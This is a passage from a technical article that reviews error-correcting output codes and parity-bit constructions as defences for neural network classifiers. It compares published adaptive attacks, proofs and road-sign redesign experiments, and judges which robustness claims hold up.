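They noticed that an attack could often change one bit of a coded network while the others hardly moved. This is the independence that the defence aims for, and they used it to fix the bits one by one. If t₁, t₂, … are the bits of the target codeword, written as +1 and −1, and z₁, z₂, … are the network's logits, the attack looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

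‖δ‖ − λ · min(2t₁z₁, 2t₂z₂, …, c).

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second acts on whichever bit currently agrees least with the target codeword. The constant c sets the margin by which each bit must match its target value, and the program searches for a suitable λ. Because the formula uses the logits directly, the gradient does not vanish when the outputs saturate.

Zhang and colleagues gave each bit its own branch of ten layers, on top of six shared layers. They attacked 300 images from each of three data sets. The table gives their results for the most thorough search, and for the Carlini–Wagner attack on an ordinary network. The size of the change is its root mean square over the image, as a percentage of the brightness range, calculated from the signal-to-noise ratios they report.

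| Data set | Code | Success against coded network | Size of change | Success against one-hot network | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16 bits, 10 classes | 98.6% | 1.20% | 100% | 1.00% |
| German traffic signs | 32 bits, 32 classes | 93.3% | 1.13% | 81.5% | 0.75% |
| MNIST | 16 bits, 10 classes | 72.3% | 7.63% | 78.0% | 5.44% |

The code provided some protection, since the successful perturbations were 20% to 50% larger than for the one-hot networks. But on the photographs and traffic signs, they were still only about 1% of the brightness range. The code does little to explain the attack's lower success rate on MNIST, because the rate was about the same for the one-hot network.

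The choice of attack mattered most for the longest code, which had 32 bits. An adapted Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 42.3% of the traffic signs, less than half the new attack's success rate. Testing with only the older attack would have made the 32-bit code seem to give substantial protection.

Verma and Swami had also hoped that a coded network would have low confidence under attack, which could then serve as an alarm. Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker could avoid this alarm by raising c from 0 to 5. On CIFAR-10, the average probability of the attacker's chosen class rose from 0.546 to 0.993, higher than the 0.908 that the network gave the correct class on clean images. The perturbations grew by about 43%, and the attack's success rate fell only from 88.0% to 82.7% (these runs used a shorter search than the one in the table).

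### An attacker without the weights

Both of these attacks require the network's weights. A company that offers a classifier over the internet can keep its weights secret, so a defence that fails against a white-box attacker might still be useful there. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defences, including Verma and Swami's, against attackers who don't have the weights.

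The attacker has some of the training images and labels them by querying the defended network. The attacker then trains a substitute network to reproduce these labels, runs a gradient attack on the substitute, and submits the resulting images to the defended network. This attack never uses the defence's gradients, so numerical problems in the decoder cannot block it.

Mahmood and colleagues measured how much each of nine defences changed accuracy compared with an undefended network under the same kind of attack. They varied the attacker's share of the training data from 1% to 100%. On CIFAR-10, the output code lowered accuracy against every attacker with at least a quarter of the data and raised it only against the attacker with 1%. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing, it raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 percentage points. Small gains were common among the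 defences, and seven of the nine improved accuracy by less than 25 points under every attack tried with the full training data.

### A separate network for every bit

The networks in these tests shared some of their layers between bits. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, suspected that this sharing was the weak point and gave each bit a complete, separate network. They also generated code matrices at random. For 16 bits, they accepted a matrix only if every two columns differed in at least three classes, even after all the signs in one column were reversed. Sylvester's pairs, which differ in two classes, would fail this test.

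They took over several elements of the 2020 attack. They tried the usual measure of error and the hinge loss, with and without the squeezing function, and kept any successful perturbation found along the way. Each attack ran for 200 steps on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, with changes of up to 0.031. For the 16-bit code, accuracy under the most successful attack was:

- 1.4% with groups of four bits sharing most of their layers
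- 7.1% with groups of two
- 26.4% with a separate network for each bit.

The accuracy of an ensemble of 16 ordinary one-hot networks, also fully separate, fell to almost zero, so having many networks was not enough. The code probably helped by giving each network a different task, although the coded networks also trained with a different loss. The advantage was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where the coded networks reached 29.0% and the 16 ordinary networks 10.5% under changes of up to 0.06.

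Philippon and Gagné also counted the wrong bits in the attacked images, the closest these studies come to measuring independence directly. With shared layers, the most common count was eight, the minimum distance of the code, as one would expect if the attack had moved the output all the way to another class's codeword, where error correction returns the wrong class. With separate networks, the counts were more spread out, and many were near four, where the code no longer guarantees correction.

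If codeword distance were what protected the network, longer codes should have done better. With fully separate networks they did worse:

| Bits | Minimum distance | Classes in which two columns must differ | Accuracy, pixel changes up to 0.031 | Accuracy, Euclidean length up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 3 | 26.4% | 27.0% |
| 32 | 16 | 2 (1 after reversing signs) | 25.0% | 20.9% |
| 64 | 32 | 1 | 23.6% | 16.3% |

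Philippon and Gagné attribute the decline to the difficulty of finding well-separated columns. With only ten classes, 64 such columns are harder to find than 16, so they had to relax the separation requirement as the codes grew. Where four bits shared their layers, longer codes did help a little against changes of up to 0.031, raising accuracy from 1.4% with 16 bits to 5.6% with 64.

The 26.4% is probably too high. Philippon and Gagné used only untargeted attacks. They did not target each of the nine wrong classes in turn, which was one of the steps that had cut the earlier ensemble's accuracy from below 20% to below 5%. They also scored each attack separately, whereas a real attacker could try several on the same image and use any that worked. One point in favour of their result is that accuracy fell to about zero once the permitted change reached 0.08, so their graph lacks the warning sign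 found in the 2019 model's results.

### Learning the code from the images

These codes use a matrix fixed before training. *Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, 2025) instead has the network learn the codewords. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image and different outputs for different images. The codeword of a class is the average output for images of that class, so its entries need not be 0 or 1. Additional terms in the training objective push the codewords apart and discourage similar columns.

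Of Chou and Chen's three variants, the one that best withstood projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10 kept 14.51% accuracy, while an ordinary network fell to 0%. On Fashion-MNIST the same variant kept 35.09%, against 7.75%. On traffic signs it kept 12.96%, against 1.79%, but its accuracy on clean images was only 57.85%, compared with 92% for the ordinary network. They do not state how large the perturbations were, so their percentages aren't comparable with Philippon and Gagné's. Chou and Chen tested only projected gradient descent and a one-step version of it, and did not adapt either attack to the learned code. Neither comparison model had an output code, so it is unclear whether a learned code is better than a Hadamard or random one.

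### Adding adversarial training

Philippon and Gagné reached their highest accuracy by combining the code with adversarial training, attacking each bit's network separately and training it on its own perturbations. The usual method, which Song and colleagues had applied to their coded network, creates perturbations that fool the whole ensemble and trains every bit on them. Fooling a 16-bit ensemble may take only four wrong bits, so most of the networks train on perturbations that do not target them.

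Adversarial training with two attack steps per image raised accuracy under projected gradient descent to 41.6%, compared with 34.2% for the usual method. Accuracy on clean images was 80.7%, about five points lower than without adversarial training. Five steps raised accuracy under attack to 44.2% but lowered clean accuracy to 75.2%.

These scores are no better than those of adversarial training without a code. In Verma and Swami's experiments, the adversarially trained one-hot network had 87.1% accuracy on clean images and 47.0% under projected gradient descent with the same limit on pixel changes. This is only a rough comparison, because that network was much larger and faced a different version of the attack. Philippon and Gagné did not train a one-hot network of similar size in the same way, which would have isolated the contribution of the code.

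Song and colleagues did make such a comparison, and adding the code gave 69.4% accuracy, well above adversarial training alone. That gain deserves little weight because their network shares most of its early layers between bits, the arrangement that did worst in Philippon and Gagné's tests. Their attempts at stronger attacks also left accuracy higher than the ordinary attack did. When Philippon and Gagné applied the same kind of training to separate networks and used their own attacks, accuracy never exceeded 38.1%.

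## A guarantee from one added parity bit

Researchers can only measure how well an output code works, because they cannot predict how far a perturbation will move a trained network's outputs. In *CodNN*, Raviv and colleagues instead prove robustness for very simple coded neurons, whose inputs and outputs are all +1 or −1. In their main result, the weights are also +1 or −1, as in binarised neural networks, which engineers use to save memory and power. One extra bit per layer then guarantees protection against a single missing input.

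### Coded neurons

The neurons in *CodNN* compute

τ(x) = sign(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − θ),

where θ is a threshold and sign gives +1 for zero or a positive number and −1 for a negative number. The points where the weighted sum equals θ form the neuron's decision boundary. In this notation the bit 0 becomes +1 and the bit 1 becomes −1, so the parity bit of a string is simply the product of its entries.

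To protect a neuron, a designer chooses a triple (E, v, μ), which Raviv and colleagues call a solution. The encoder E turns the n inputs x into a codeword of m bits, v is a list of m new weights, and μ is a new threshold. The coded neuron computes sign(E(x) · v − μ). It reads the damaged codeword without a decoder, and it only has to output the correct bit, not recover the inputs.

An erased input counts as 0, and a flipped input has its sign reversed. A coded neuron is r-robust if it gives the original answer on all 2ⁿ inputs whenever t erasures and s flips satisfy

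t + 2s ≤ r,

wherever they fall. A 1-robust neuron therefore survives any single erasure, and a 2-robust neuron survives any two erasures or any single flip. (The preprint of *CodNN* prints this condition with "<", but the published version has "≤", which the proofs require.)

Raviv and colleagues look for a single encoder that serves every neuron in a layer. An encoder designed for one neuron could calculate τ(x) itself and send m copies of it, which would make that neuron (m − 1)-robust. But the encoder would then do all of the neuron's computation, and every other neuron in the layer would need its own set of copies. They consider only linear codes, in which each encoded bit is the product of some of the inputs.

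### Distance to the boundary

An erasure changes one entry of the codeword by 1, and a flip changes it by 2. The ℓ1 distance adds up the sizes of these changes, so t erasures and s flips move the codeword by t + 2s. Euclidean distance would be misleading here because four erasures and one flip both have a Euclidean length of 2, yet with weights of ±1 the four erasures can shift the neuron's sum by 4 and the flip only by 2.

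The ℓ1 distance from a codeword z to the boundary is

|z · v − μ| / max |vᵢ|.

Changing an entry by one unit changes the sum by the size of that entry's weight, so the shortest route to the boundary changes the entries with the largest weights. The minimum distance d of a coded neuron is the length of the shortest such route from any of its codewords. Faults with t + 2s < d cannot bring any codeword to the boundary. The same inequality holds for ordinary codes, where d is the smallest distance between two codewords. If t + 2s equals d, the sum may equal μ, in which case the neuron outputs +1, which may be wrong.

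Raviv and colleagues turn this into an exact test. A coded neuron is r-robust if and only if it passes three checks:

- It agrees with the original neuron when nothing is damaged.
- Every codeword whose answer is +1 lies at a distance of at least r from the boundary.
- Every codeword whose answer is −1 lies further away than r.

The distances here are measured to the part of the boundary where every entry is between −1 and 1, because no erasure or flip can push an entry outside that range. Proving that the conditions are necessary requires showing that an attacker gains nothing from fractional changes. Raviv and colleagues left this step for a later version, but it is short. Because the sum is linear, the attacker does best by changing each of the most useful entries by 2, which flips it. With a whole-number budget, at most one entry is then left with a change of 1, which is an erasure.

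Without a code, a neuron whose answer depends on its input cannot guarantee that answer after even one erasure. Changing an input with answer +1 into an input with answer −1, one bit at a time, must switch the answer at some step, so two inputs that differ in a single position have different answers. Erasing that position makes the two inputs identical, so the neuron must be wrong about one of them.

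### Replication and the Fourier solution

Raviv and colleagues rate a solution by its relative distance d/m, or distance per bit. The obvious method, sending ℓ copies of the input, multiplies the sum and the threshold by ℓ and leaves the largest weight unchanged. If the uncoded neuron has distance δ, the copies have distance ℓδ and length ℓn, so the relative distance remains δ/n.

With weights of ±1, δ is 1. The possible sums of n terms of ±1 are −n, −n + 2, …, n, so neighbouring values differ by 2. A threshold between two neighbouring values can move to their midpoint without changing any answer, which puts it one unit from the nearest possible sums. Two copies therefore give distance 2 and protect against one erasure.

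For general weights, finding δ is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. With a threshold of 0, even checking whether δ is zero means checking whether the weights can be split into two groups with equal totals. An engineer may therefore not know how many copies a large neuron needs.

A more elaborate solution uses Fourier analysis. Any function of ±1 inputs can be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of products of the inputs, such as x₁, x₁x₂ or x₁x₂x₃, where the weights are called Fourier coefficients. If the encoder sends every product and the neuron uses the coefficients as its weights, the total is exactly τ(x), which is +1 or −1. The minimum distance is then 1 divided by the largest coefficient, excluding the constant.

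For a neuron with 783 inputs, weights of ±1 and threshold 0, the largest coefficient is about 0.0285, so the distance is about 35. But there are 2^783 − 1 products, a 236-digit number, and no machine could send them all. Raviv and colleagues therefore call the solution impractical.

The coefficients do suggest which bits are worth adding. For an odd number of inputs and threshold 0, the parity bit, which is the product of all the inputs, has a coefficient as large as that of any single input, and every other product has a smaller one.

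### The parity proof

Suppose the weights are all ±1, and let k be the number of positions where the input xᵢ differs from the weight wᵢ. Each agreement adds 1 to the sum and each disagreement subtracts 1, so the sum is n − 2k. The neuron answers +1 as long as k is no larger than some limit k₀. With the threshold at the midpoint, this limit is

k₀ = (n − θ − 1)/2.

The encoder appends the parity bit p = x₁x₂…xₙ. The coded neuron keeps its original weights and threshold and gives p the weight (−1)^k₀ · w₁w₂…wₙ. Multiplying all the xᵢ by all the wᵢ produces one factor of −1 for each disagreement, so the parity bit contributes (−1)^(k + k₀) to the sum. This is +1 if k and k₀ are both even or both odd, and −1 otherwise. Near the boundary, the sums are:

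| Disagreements | k₀ − 2 | k₀ − 1 | k₀ | k₀ + 1 | k₀ + 2 | k₀ + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sum minus threshold | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| Contribution of the parity bit | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Coded sum minus threshold | 6 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −6 |

The parity bit pushes the two cases nearest the boundary away from it. It pulls their outer neighbours inwards, but these were three units away and can spare one. Every sign stays the same, and no coded sum is closer to the threshold than 2. Since all the weights still have size 1, the minimum distance is 2. The methods compare as follows for neurons with ±1 weights:

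| Construction | Bits | Minimum distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | n | 1 | 1/n |
| ℓ copies | ℓn | ℓ | 1/n |
| Fourier solution | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1/largest coefficient | vanishingly small for large n |
| Parity bit | n + 1 | 2 | 2/(n + 1) |

Every neuron in the layer uses the same parity bit, and only the bit's weight differs. No shorter code could protect all ±1 neurons against an erasure. For any two inputs, some ±1 neuron produces different outputs, so the encoder must assign them different codewords. With only n bits, the 2ⁿ codewords would include every string of that length. Some pairs of codewords would therefore differ in a single position, and erasing that position would make them identical.

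If the digit reader had black-and-white pixels, weights of ±1 and sign neurons in every layer, the parity code would add 256 + 128 + 10 = 394 weights to the existing 234,752. Sending every input twice would double the number of weights.

The real digit reader also differs in its last layer, where it picks the largest of ten sums instead of taking ten separate signs. The shared parity bit guarantees the signs but not this choice. Comparing two sums involves only the inputs on which the two digits' weights differ, so to protect the comparison in the same way, the encoder would need the parity of just those inputs. That generally means a different parity bit for each of the 45 pairs of digits.

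### A neuron with three inputs

Raviv and colleagues illustrate the method with the neuron sign(x₁ + x₂ − x₃). Here k₀ = 1 and the product of the weights is −1, so the parity bit gets the weight +1. The coded neuron is

sign(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + x₁x₂x₃).

Its sum is always 2 or −2. Half of this sum is the neuron's Fourier expansion, because all other products have coefficient 0. So for this small neuron, the parity solution is the Fourier solution without the unused bits.

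Take the input (1, −1, 1). The original sum is −1, so the right answer is −1. The parity bit is also −1, and the coded sum is 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −2. A single fault changes it as follows:

| Damaged bit | Sum if erased | Sum if flipped |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −3 | −4 |
| x₂ | −1 | 0 |
| x₃ | −1 | 0 |
| Parity bit | −1 | 0 |

The coded neuron gives the correct output after any single erasure. Without the parity bit, erasing x₂ would leave a sum of 1 − 1 = 0 and give the wrong output, +1. But the coded neuron is also wrong if x₂ flips, which makes its sum 0, or if x₂ and x₃ are both erased.

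For each of the four inputs whose answer is −1, three of the four possible flips cause a mistake. The four inputs whose answer is +1 are safe from single flips, because a sum of 0 also gives +1. In total, 12 of the 32 input-flip combinations give a wrong answer.

### The price of tolerating a flip

A coded neuron with ±1 weights needs a distance of 3 to survive any single flip. Sending the input three times achieves this with 3n bits. Sending the parity codeword twice takes 2n + 2 bits, which is fewer than 3n for any neuron with more than two inputs. It also doubles the distance to 4, so the neuron can tolerate an erasure in addition to the flip. With 784 inputs, the codeword has 1,570 bits instead of 2,352.

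A neuron that has to tolerate only one flip needs only one of the two parity bits. The copy with a parity bit keeps the sum at least 2 units from the threshold, and the plain copy adds at least 1 more on the same side. This gives distance 3 with 2n + 1 bits. By the same reasoning, s coded copies and one plain copy tolerate s flips with (s + 1)n + s bits, whereas replication needs (2s + 1)n. For large s, the coded scheme uses about half as many bits as replication.

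Even so, the repeated parity code adds 786 bits, while a Hamming-type code can correct one flip among 784 bits with only ten check bits. Ten checks have 1,024 possible outcomes, which is enough to cover the 795 cases (an error in any of the 794 positions, or no error). However, the Hamming-type code needs a decoder to repair the inputs before they reach the neuron.

A single parity bit does not even make random flips less harmful in a large neuron. Take a neuron with 784 inputs, weights of ±1 and threshold 1, and suppose that all input strings are equally likely. The chance that one fault at a random position changes the answer is:

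| Fault | Without a code | With one parity bit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1.4% | 0% |
| Flip | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Without the code, a flip can carry an input across the boundary from either side. The code protects inputs whose answer is +1 from a single flip, but this gain is cancelled because about twice as many of the other inputs are at risk as before, with sums just two units below the threshold.

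The percentages are low because most inputs are far from the boundary, typically by about 22 units. *Bit Error Tolerance Metrics for Binarized Neural Networks* (2021) uses this distance to measure how many sign flips in the weights a neuron can withstand for a given input. If the sum is 21 units from the threshold, it takes at least 11 flips to change the answer, even without a code. A guarantee for all inputs matters most when an attacker can search for the few close to the boundary.

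The parity bit guarantees the right answer if an attacker erases one value, but not if the attacker flips a bit, for example by turning a black pixel white. Raviv and colleagues conclude more broadly that their method makes binarised networks robust to adversarial tampering with the input.

The result also applies to weights. A ±1 weight that becomes 0 has the same effect as an erased input, and a weight with the wrong sign has the same effect as a flipped input. Each neuron can therefore tolerate one weight becoming 0, but not always one changing sign. *Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Coding* (2020) accordingly reviews coded neurons as a complement to codes that protect the weights in memory.

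### Whole-number weights

Raviv and colleagues extend the parity code to neurons with whole-number weights. In principle this covers every sign neuron, since each has an equivalent with whole-number weights. The encoder repeats each input xᵢ as many times as the size of its weight, so a weight of 3 becomes three weights of 1. The result is a ±1 neuron with W inputs, where W is the sum of the sizes of all the weights, and one parity bit again gives it distance 2. Inputs repeated an even number of times cancel out of the parity bit, so the bit is the product of the inputs with odd weights.

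Take the neuron sign(2x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1). Its coded version reads x₁ twice, x₂ and x₃ once each, and the parity bit x₂x₃:

sign(x₁ + x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + x₂x₃ − 1).

These five bits protect it against one erasure. Plain replication would need three copies of the input, or nine bits, because one of the weights is twice as large as the smallest distance between a sum and the threshold.

The relative distance is 2/(W + 1), compared with δ/n for replication. Parity therefore gives more distance per bit only if

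W < 2n/δ − 1.

The condition can fail when the weights are larger than necessary. A neuron with weights (2, 2, 2) and threshold 0 gives the same answers as one with weights (1, 1, 1). Both have δ = 1, and the right-hand side of the condition is 5 for both. The smaller weights satisfy the condition because their W is 3, but the larger ones fail it because their W is 6. The condition may be hard to check for a large neuron, since it depends on δ.

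Encoding the inputs this way makes the code depend on the neuron's weights, so neurons in the same layer may need different numbers of copies and different parity bits. The guarantee also treats the copies as separate inputs. If x₁ disappears before the encoder has copied it, the neuron in the example loses two bits at once. For the input (−1, 1, −1), the sum then rises from −2 to 0, which gives the wrong answer. The codewords can also become very long. With 784 weights of average size 40, for example, the neuron would need 31,361 bits.

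### From layer to layer

Raviv and colleagues add a parity gate to every layer of the network. The gate multiplies the layer's outputs together and sends the product to the next layer as an extra input.

If each neuron in the second layer loses one of its inputs, all of them still give the right answers, so the third layer receives the same values it would have received without faults. The third layer can then tolerate its own losses, and errors do not build up, however many layers there are. In a digit reader made of sign neurons, each of the 394 neurons could lose one incoming connection, and all ten outputs would still be correct.

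This assumes that the parity gate reads the outputs before the fault occurs, and that the gate itself works. If the gate fails and sends nothing, each neuron in the next layer loses one input, its parity bit. The guarantee covers that loss but no more, so a second missing input could cause an error.

A gate that sends the wrong sign is more dangerous. Every neuron with k₀ + 1 disagreements then has a sum exactly at its threshold and outputs +1 instead of −1. An uncoded neuron would have output −1 correctly, since its ordinary inputs are undamaged. One faulty gate can cause this error in many neurons at once because they all share its output.

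A parity gate also needs more than one neuron, because a sign neuron can only check whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, while parity changes every time any input flips. Raviv and colleagues cite a 1959 result by Saburo Muroga on how to build the gate from several neurons. One simple design for 256 inputs uses 256 neurons to check whether at least one input is −1, at least two are, and so on. One more neuron combines their outputs with alternating signs. In ordinary electronics, 255 two-input gates can compute the same parity. The proof does not cover errors in any of these added parts. *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (2022) examines networks in which the correcting neurons can also fail.

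An engineer can add the parity code to a finished network without any training data. The original weights stay the same, and a formula gives the weight of each new connection. For ±1 weights, the formula only requires counting the minus signs and checking whether k₀ is odd or even. When there are no faults, every coded neuron gives the same output as the original on every input, so the network's accuracy cannot change.

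Washington University in St. Louis offers the technology for licensing on a page titled *Error correcting codes for robust, secure deep neural networks*. The page mentions a patent application and lists among the technology's advantages that it needs no retraining. It also advertises high resilience to malicious and random noise, and private computation. These claims go well beyond protection against one erasure per neuron, and *CodNN* contains no result about privacy.

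### Open questions and later work

Raviv and colleagues report no experiments. They did not measure the accuracy of a coded network on any data set or test one on faulty hardware. The proof does not need such tests, but without them it is unclear how often real faults are single erasures, or how much accuracy a network would lose by switching to two-valued inputs and weights in the first place. They list four theoretical questions as open:

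- Can the method work with other activation functions, especially smooth ones such as the logistic function?
- Is there a code for ±1 neurons with a relative distance above 2/(n + 1)?
- Which other families of neurons allow a guarantee?
- What are the fundamental trade-offs between the number of inputs, the length of the code and its distance?

The proof is hard to extend to other activation functions because it relies on the neuron's output staying the same when its sum changes slightly. A logistic neuron's output shifts slightly whenever an input is missing, so a guarantee would have to specify how large a shift is acceptable and account for how shifts add up over many layers. *Enhancing Robustness of Neural Networks through Fourier Stabilization* (Raviv, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) covers logistic, tanh and ReLU neurons, but it treats each as a yes-or-no decision and improves its average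 distance from the boundary, without a guarantee for every input. Lu and colleagues, who cite *CodNN* as a provable method that needs no retraining, work with real-valued weights and sums, but their method needs a separate step to find and remove the errors.

The most direct sequel is Raviv's *Robust neural computation from error correcting codes* (2021). He distinguishes an attacker who can choose the input from one who must attack a random one. When the attacker can choose, protecting a binarised neuron is related to constructing linear codes with restricted weight patterns, where a codeword's weight is its number of ones. From this he derives the same guarantee again, the parity code's protection against one erasure. For random inputs, he shows that a neuron's Fourier coefficients determine its best weights for any code, and reports experiments in which these weights improve the balance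 between accuracy and robustness.

A short calculation shows how much room there is for a better code. Take any linear code that serves all ±1 neurons with 783 inputs, and scale the weights so that the largest is 1. Consider the neuron with threshold 0. For every input x, the coded sum must lie at least d from the threshold on the correct side, so

τ(x) · (E(x) · v − μ) ≥ d.

Averaging over all inputs eliminates the threshold μ, because the neuron outputs +1 and −1 equally often. This leaves a sum of m terms, one for each encoded bit, and each term is a weight multiplied by a Fourier coefficient. The largest coefficient is 0.0285, so d/m cannot exceed 0.0285. The parity code's relative distance, d/m, is 2/784, or about 0.0026. Another linear code could therefore have at most about 11 times that relative distance, though such a code may not exist.

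In *Function-Correcting Codes*, Lenz, Bitar and colleagues (2021) study a more general problem, in which a receiver wants to know only some function of a message, not the message itself. The sender transmits the message with some extra bits, and up to t of the transmitted bits may flip. If the function has two possible values, the sender can protect it by appending 2t copies of its value, and no code with fewer extra bits can always recover that value.

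A ±1 neuron can reach this figure without a separate decoder. Its own inputs keep the sum at least 1 unit from the threshold, and 2t copies of the right answer add 2t more, which is enough to withstand t flips. With 784 inputs, a single neuron could tolerate one flip with two extra bits instead of 785 or 786. But the encoder would have to calculate the neuron's answer first, and Raviv and colleagues had ruled out that kind of solution.

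Lenz and colleagues also show why a shared encoder needs more extra bits. If the function the receiver will compute isn't known in advance, the encoder has to use an ordinary error-correcting code that protects the whole message. The same is true if the function gives a different value for every message, as the combined answers of a large layer may do. Correcting one flip among 784 inputs then takes at least ten extra bits. The best construction described above needs 785, and nobody seems to have shown how much of this difference is unavoidable when the receiver is a single neuron that can only add up its inputs. *Optimal redundancy of function-correcting codes* (2025) studies how the smallest possible number of extra bits depends on the function, the message length and the number of errors. Its definition allows any decoding method, so lower bounds of this kind also apply to coded neurons,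 but a code that meets them may require more computation than one neuron can do.

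## Why the code must be applied before the noise

The parity bit protects a neuron only against errors that occur after encoding. Let x be the true input, E the encoder, δ a change to the input and e an error in the encoded values. An error after encoding gives the neuron E(x) + e, a damaged version of the right codeword. But when the input changes before encoding, the neuron receives E(x + δ), which is a valid codeword for the wrong input, so every check passes and a decoder finds no error to correct.

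The coded version of the neuron sign(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) adds the parity bit x₁x₂x₃ to the sum. For the input (1, 1, 1), the right answer is +1 and the coded sum is 2. If x₂ flips after encoding, the sum falls to 0 and the answer is still +1. If x₂ flips before encoding, the encoder receives (1, −1, 1) and produces a parity bit of −1. The coded sum is then −2, which is further on the wrong side of zero than the uncoded neuron's sum of −1.

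The same is true of a whole network, because a coded neuron agrees with the original neuron on every undamaged codeword. If an attacker changes an image before the encoder reads it, the encoder produces an undamaged codeword for the changed image, and the coded network gives the same answer as the uncoded one. The robustness to tampered inputs that Raviv and colleagues claim for *CodNN* therefore holds only if the parity bit is computed before the attacker changes the input.

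Applying the code before the noise is not enough if the attacker can also change the redundancy. These codes are not secret, so an attacker who can change as many symbols as the minimum distance can turn some codewords into others. With the parity code, this takes two flips, one in the message and one in the parity bit.

### A sticker, a cable and a hidden layer

Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign, a camera photographs the sign, and a program in the car adds redundancy to the pixels. The encoder receives only the altered image, so it calculates a parity bit that matches the sticker, and the attacker does not have to tamper with the redundancy. Washington University in St. Louis says in its licensing advertisement that redundancy "guarantees correct classification" of a stop sign with stickers on it, but this cannot be true of redundancy added to the photograph.

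A code is more useful on the cable between the camera and the processor. If the camera encodes each image before sending it, noise on the cable damages a codeword, as in any communication channel. The processor can then decode the image before passing it to the network, so the neurons do not have to change. If the processor adds the redundancy only when the image arrives, the code cannot correct noise from the cable.

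An attacker with access to the cable can alter both the pixels and the check bits. The code stops this attacker only if the number of changes stays within the code's limit. An attacker who can replace the whole message can encode a different image. Engineers guard against that with a message authentication code, a check value that nobody can calculate without a secret key. Neither method helps against the sticker, because it alters the sign before the camera encodes and transmits the image.

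The parity gate between two layers protects the connections, which carry the values after the gate has read them, but not the neurons that produce the values. If a worn-out neuron outputs −1 instead of +1, the gate includes the wrong value in its product, so the next layer receives a valid codeword. An adversarial image also produces valid codewords in every layer, because each neuron correctly processes what it receives. An attacker would need access to the hardware to tamper with this redundancy. Raviv and colleagues present parity between layers mainly as protection against hardware failures.

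### Redundancy on the sign itself

For stickers, *CodNN* uses a different example, where the stop sign itself carries the redundancy. This is the right order, because the manufacturer adds the redundancy before anyone adds a sticker. But whoever adds the sticker can also cover the redundancy. The parity theorem allows each neuron only one erased input, and a sticker normally covers many pixels.

It is also unclear what the manufacturer should print, because the parity bit depends on every pixel of a photograph that nobody has taken yet, and a small movement of the camera can change it. The manufacturer does know what kind of sign it is, and can repeat that information across the surface. *CodNN* rules out sending copies of a neuron's output because the encoder would have to calculate it first, but the manufacturer doesn't have to calculate the sign's type.

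*RED* (Yang, 2024) applies this principle to signs, using what is in effect a repetition code for the class. Each class has its own background, a grid of coloured squares. Training adjusts the colours and the classifier together until the classifier can recognise a sign from a small part of it. To classify a photograph, the program hides most of the image and records the classifier's guess from the visible part. It repeats this for other parts and takes a majority vote.

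Yang tested it on LISA, a collection of 16 types of US road sign, and on GTSRB, which has 43 types of German sign. The attacks used stickers, or patches covering 10% or 30% of the image:

| Signs | Method | No attack | Stickers | 10% patch | 30% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, standard | Whole image | 99% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| US, standard | Vote | 82% | 88% | 75% | 63% |
| US, redesigned | Vote | 99% | 99% | 99% | 95% |
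| German, standard | Whole image | 99% | 20% | 15% | 2% |
| German, standard | Vote | 84% | 75% | 91% | 87% |
| German, redesigned | Vote | 99% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

The vote works poorly on standard signs because a small part of a sign often doesn't identify it. With 13% of the image visible, the classifier recognised 50% of the standard US signs and 96% of those with a 3 × 3 grid. On the German signs, the grid raised accuracy from 48% to 61% with 13% visible, and from 71% to 98% with 20% visible. Yang also printed four signs from each collection and took about 50 photographs of each. Accuracy on the photographs was at least 93% under every attack, including one that spread several small patches over the sign to defeat the vote.

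Some of the attacks seem to have been weak. On standard German signs, the vote was right more often with a 10% patch than without one, which should not happen if the patch is well chosen. The vote also guarantees less than the table suggests. Suppose each view is a square covering 13% of the image, placed anywhere and wrapping around at the edges. A square patch covering 10% of the image touches about 46% of these views, so most are untouched. One covering 30% touches about 82%, so the right answer then depends on how well the classifier handles partly covered views. An attacker could also print the grid of a speed limit sign on the patch, so that the views it covers vote for that class.

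Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, instead change the official standard for signs so that a network is less likely to confuse them. In coding terms, they look for codewords that are further apart, whereas Yang repeats the message. For each type of sign, they try several symbols, train a network on attacked images of each one, and keep the symbol that gives the highest accuracy under attack. They then adjust the colours of the symbols while continuing to train the network.

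Shua and colleagues designed separate signs against two kinds of attacker, one who makes small changes to the digital image and one who covers about 5% of it with a patch. They left protection against both at once to future work. They report up to 25.18% higher accuracy under attack than the best existing methods. In a user study, people recognised the signs designed against one kind of attacker as well as standard signs, and those designed against the other slightly less well. The study covered seven symbols, which a program pasted into photographs of Austrian road signs.

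A redesigned sign is protected before either kind of attack occurs. But this approach only works for objects manufactured to a standard. As Yang points out, nobody can print a pattern on pedestrians or wild animals.

### Thermometer encoding

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence in which the network encodes its input after the attack. It replaces every pixel with a row of bits, one for each of several brightness levels. A bit is 1 if the pixel is brighter than its level. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding was meant to make the network respond less linearly to its input, not to correct errors.

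Thermometer encoding is applied after an attacker has changed the pixel, so it encodes the changed value. If the attacker raises a pixel from 0.69 to 0.721, the encoder outputs 1111111000, exactly as it would for an unaltered pixel of 0.721. Even if thermometer encoding were applied before the attack, it would be useless as an error-correcting code, because the codewords for neighbouring levels differ in only one bit.

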